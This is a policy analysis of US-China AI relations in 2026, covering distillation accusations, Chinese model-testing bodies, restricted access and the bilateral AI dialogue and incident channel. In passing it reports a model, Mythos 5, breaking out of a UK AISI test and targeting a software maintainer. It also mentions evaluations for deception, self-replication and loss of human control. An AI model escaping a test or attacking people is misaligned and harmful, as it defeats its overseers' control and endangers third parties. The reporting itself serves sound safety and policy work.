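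The institute already has the 100 scenarios from the October study. It could run them on two open-weight models, the Chinese GLM-5.3 and the American gpt-oss, without asking either developer for access. If it published both results in equal detail, neither the need for access nor the developer's nationality would determine what the public learned.

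## China's replies, China's own tests and the talks of 2026

In September 2026, three American security agencies issued a statement accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. The statement contained no test results. China's government replied within a day with a threat. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 nine days after the agencies' statement.

### An accusation of copying

Developers often distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). In a joint advisory, the agencies said this had been happening since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government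 awareness". They said developers reached Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok indirectly, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, lists six accused companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Two Chinese ministries responded the day after the US made the claims. The security firm Graphistry had suggested much the same about GLM-5.2 in June, but a private firm's suspicion didn't oblige any government to reply.

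The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She still urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations and to honour the understandings that Trump and Xi had reached. She said China's progress in AI came from its self-reliance in science and technology.

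The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, but it also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It had already said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Treating borrowing as normal is somewhat at odds with the other ministry's answer, which credits Chinese engineers with the progress.

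The threat also came from the commerce ministry, which runs China's export controls and its unreliable entity list. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies under the pretext of countering distillation. Because the condition concerns restrictions on companies, Washington could repeat the accusation without meeting it.

Chen and Li complained that the American agencies had provided no evidence, while ABC News noted that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations. Both could be right, because an agency can explain how a company might disguise its purchases without releasing the account records that would prove the company did so. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to reporters.

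### Does an accusation cost more than a score?

It is less clear what Beijing said about CAISI's evaluations, if anything, so its replies can't be strictly compared. The events that followed are easier to compare. Three days after CAISI ranked GLM-5.3, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan to discuss AI, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi's visit also went ahead. Both governments wanted to meet, and neither the ranking nor the advisory stopped them.

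Even so, an accusation is likely to do more political damage than a low score. A low score means a company's product is behind, which the company can dispute, fix or ignore. Z.ai had little to rebut in September, since it had itself advertised its model's hacking ability. But the advisory alleged wrongdoing and implicated the Chinese state. Readers might have taken silence from Beijing as an admission, which may be why Mao answered a document she had not read.

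A score can cause more political trouble once somebody uses it, as the House Homeland Security Committee did with the GLM-5.3 ranking. If Congress or the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions the committee wants, Beijing would be responding to a lost market, and whether the supporting evidence came from testers or the FBI would matter little.

Nothing so far establishes that China has penalised anyone for a CAISI evaluation. China blacklisted TechInsights and announced new export controls nine days after CAISI published its first DeepSeek report, but it was much more likely responding to the US Commerce Department, which had extended its Entity List restrictions to many subsidiaries of listed companies on 29 September 2025, the day before the report. CAISI is a poor target for a direct penalty because it sells nothing in China. If Beijing wanted to retaliate, it would probably choose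 an American exporter and give another reason, so the lack of a known penalty is only weak evidence that evaluations are safe to publish.

### Who tests AI models in China

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes several organisations that do part of the work, with different ties to the government.

| Organisation | Tie to the state | Tests of American models |
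|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Network of universities, laboratories and state institutes | Does not test models itself |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research institute under the industry ministry | Asia Society mentions none |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Yes, with names |
| Concordia AI | Private organisation in Beijing | Yes, with names |
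| Industry ministry's benchmark | Run by a research centre under the ministry | No results when announced in July 2026 |

The association is the body foreign governments are most likely to mistake for a Chinese safety institute. Its organisers presented it in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, with backing from senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its members include CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can bring Chinese experts to a meeting, but it has no testers of its own and can't commit the government to anything.

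Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the most relevant tests. In a technical report of July 2025, its researchers assessed named American and Chinese models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, for risks such as hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, deception and self-replication. They sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model was in the red zone for any risk. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry.

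Those models are long out of date, but how the laboratory presented its results is still informative. A state-backed Chinese laboratory had tested American models and had a ready audience for bad news about them, yet it organised its findings by type of risk and drew no conclusion about American AI. The theory of political costs would not have predicted that. Outsiders have also taken the laboratory's work seriously. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results on extreme risks similar to his own company's. However, the laboratory does not announce government policy, so its restraint may reflect scientific habit more than a government decision.

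Concordia AI is further from the state. In November 2025 it launched a public monitoring service that tracks models from American, Chinese and European developers. In its first report, Concordia found that risks had grown over the previous year in all four areas it measured: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of human control. Asia Society considers it the most active unofficial link between Chinese and Western safety researchers. A government that disliked one of its findings could easily say that Concordia speaks only for itself.

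CAICT's position is different because it belongs to a ministry. An unfavourable CAICT report on a named American model would be the closest Chinese equivalent to CAISI's report on DeepSeek, and Washington would probably regard it as official.

The industry ministry began work on another official test in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that a research centre under the ministry was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks and six qualities, namely content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The six do not include hacking ability or help with weapons, so the benchmark's scores would be hard to compare with CAISI's.

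American models might do badly on some Chinese tests. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a content safety test written for Chinese regulators is likely to include political material. CAISI's test of Communist Party narratives had a similar bias against Chinese models.

The benchmark's stated purpose is to help industry comply with the rules. China's internet regulator requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the public. Most official testing therefore covers models on sale in China, and the leading American closed models are not sold there. Unlike CAISI, no Chinese tester in this group is known to have an order to examine a rival's products.

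### Testing American models from China

American developers also keep Chinese testers out. OpenAI blocked access to its programming service from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

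A Chinese laboratory can still download gpt-oss or another American open-weight model and test it as fully as CAISI tests DeepSeek. But it needs an intermediary or a foreign partner to reach a closed model, and it then sees only what ordinary customers see and may be breaking the developer's terms.

A safety test run this way also looks suspicious to the developer, who sees an account that hides its origin and sends long series of automated questions. The American agencies described distillation in roughly the same terms. Volume is one clue, because a test might need thousands of answers and a training set millions. But the developer can't see how the answers are used, and since the advisory it has more reason to close a doubtful account than to ask about it.

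In their article on the advisory, Chen and Li made the related complaint that mistrust between countries could damage safety testing. They cited Anthropic's refusal to give UK AISI its latest model before release. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers also argue that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, which officials in Washington tend to interpret as a demand for American technology. The researchers and the officials may both be right, since access that helps a tester would also help a competitor.

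A small number of Chinese reports on Claude or GPT would therefore be weak evidence that China was holding back out of tact. Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones, so they publish fewer reports on them.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but achieved little. Singer writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society, by contrast, says that generalists staffed the talks for both governments. A White House technology official and a State Department envoy led the American team, so both descriptions have some basis. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

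Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the idea. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", as Lawder (2026) put it in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, quoted him as expecting talks within four to eight weeks.

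They took about four months. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The consultations also covered tariffs and investment. Officials therefore have more reason to worry about an awkward evaluation, because the people it might offend are also negotiating over trade. But Stanciuc reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of their AI proposal, so they were at least trying to keep the subjects separate.

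After the Washington summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical but differ in two places. The Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Americans promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese promised one "in November". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree*, reported no major breakthroughs, though the leaders extended their trade truce by two months.

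Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi called for more coordination on the security risks of AI and said AI must stay under human control. Trump told the regional summit there that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips remained. It is not publicly known whether the November exchange on AI took place.

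The leaders were due to meet once more in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). That would make four meetings in eight months. If American officials held back reports for two weeks before each meeting, CAISI would publish none for about eight weeks in total, and a Chinese developer might release a new model during that time.

### What the incident channel covers

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it would let either government quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff it, how serious an incident had to be to warrant a warning, or what the other side should do after receiving one.

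If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, much as Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer during UK AISI's test in July, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue more broadly in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before they need a hotline.

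As Bessent described it, the channel doesn't cover test findings. If CAISI discovered a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, the flaw would be in someone else's model and might not count as an incident until somebody exploited it. The governments could widen the channel to include such warnings. Z.ai could then repair a model before releasing it, and CAISI could send warnings through the government that export law makes risky for a private American tester to give.

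A wider channel could also reduce what the public learns. The arms-control commission of 1972 let Washington keep complaints private for as long as that suited both governments. If CAISI had a confidential route to Beijing, a diplomat could ask it to raise its findings there before publishing them, and users of the model would not know that findings were being withheld.

### The pause at CAISI

The best evidence that officials can stop American evaluations comes from June 2026, between the year's first two summits. Administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluation reports while agencies implemented a new executive order, according to Asia Society, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

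The pause was short or had exceptions, since CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July. It may explain part of the nine days between that report's completion and its release. The pause confirms that officials above CAISI can halt its publications without announcing it. It is not evidence that Washington was protecting its talks with Beijing, because the reported reason was domestic and the paused reports could have been about American models.

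The executive order may have a longer-lasting effect. It sets up a classified process for judging how well advanced models can hack, and asks developers to provide access up to 30 days before release. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that published thresholds would reveal American methods. The old reports on Soviet compliance also had a classified version.

### Proposals for limiting the political choice

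The think tank CNAS has proposed a 72-hour deadline for American assessments of Chinese models, to cut the delays it had found. A deadline would remove most of the discretion over timing, making it harder for Beijing to read a message into the date. But it could also lead to rushed assessments. Japan's institute needed about 74 hours for a single run of GLM-5.3, and its first run was wrong. If the 72 hours began when a model came out, an institute in that position would have had to publish the false score or miss the deadline. If they began when testing ended, officials could postpone the end of testing. CAISI could instead publish a notice within 72 hours listing the model and the planned tests, then add scores as staff checked them.

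The two countries could also test in parallel, an idea MacCarthy and Schonander take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Each government would adopt good practices for its own reasons and share them without demanding a concession in return. For publication, this could mean that CAISI and a Chinese institute each ran the same tests on the same downloadable models, such as GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss, and published their scores. If the scores differed, outsiders could check the software settings for the cause, as the Network's members did in their pilot exercise, before suspecting politics.

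The two sides would first have to agree on who writes the tests. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, listed methods for evaluating models among the things worth exchanging, but the Concordia AI newsletter quotes her as saying China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Developers in both countries would also learn what the agreed tests were and could train their models to pass them. With no binding promise, either government could drop out as soon as a result embarrassed it.

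Singer recommends limits on what the two sides exchange. They could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. These limits would make an exchange safer and easier to defend in Congress, but neither government could check the other's most serious findings, such as an American finding that a Chinese model helps with weapons.

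Asia Society suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to discuss nuclear and biological risks first, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. It considers cyber-security especially sensitive because of American complaints about Chinese hacking and distillation. But most published government results on Chinese models concern hacking, so the talks would start with the subjects on which the two sides have the fewest public findings to compare.

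Asia Society traces much of the difficulty to what it calls an expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test models have little power, and the powerful agencies can't test models well. The clearest American example is CAISI, which has most of the government's testing skill but can't block a release. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending senior officials and technical experts to the talks together, to avoid repeating the mismatch they say occurred between the Americans and Chinese in Geneva.

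Closing the gap between testers and negotiators would help negotiators keep their promises, but it could make findings less believable by removing the kind of separation that protects IAEA inspectors. If CAISI's director also negotiated with Beijing, he would have to decide whether to publish a report that might disrupt his own talks, and Chinese readers would have even more reason to treat the score as a bargaining position. Negotiators could bring testers as advisers and leave the decision to publish to someone outside the talks.
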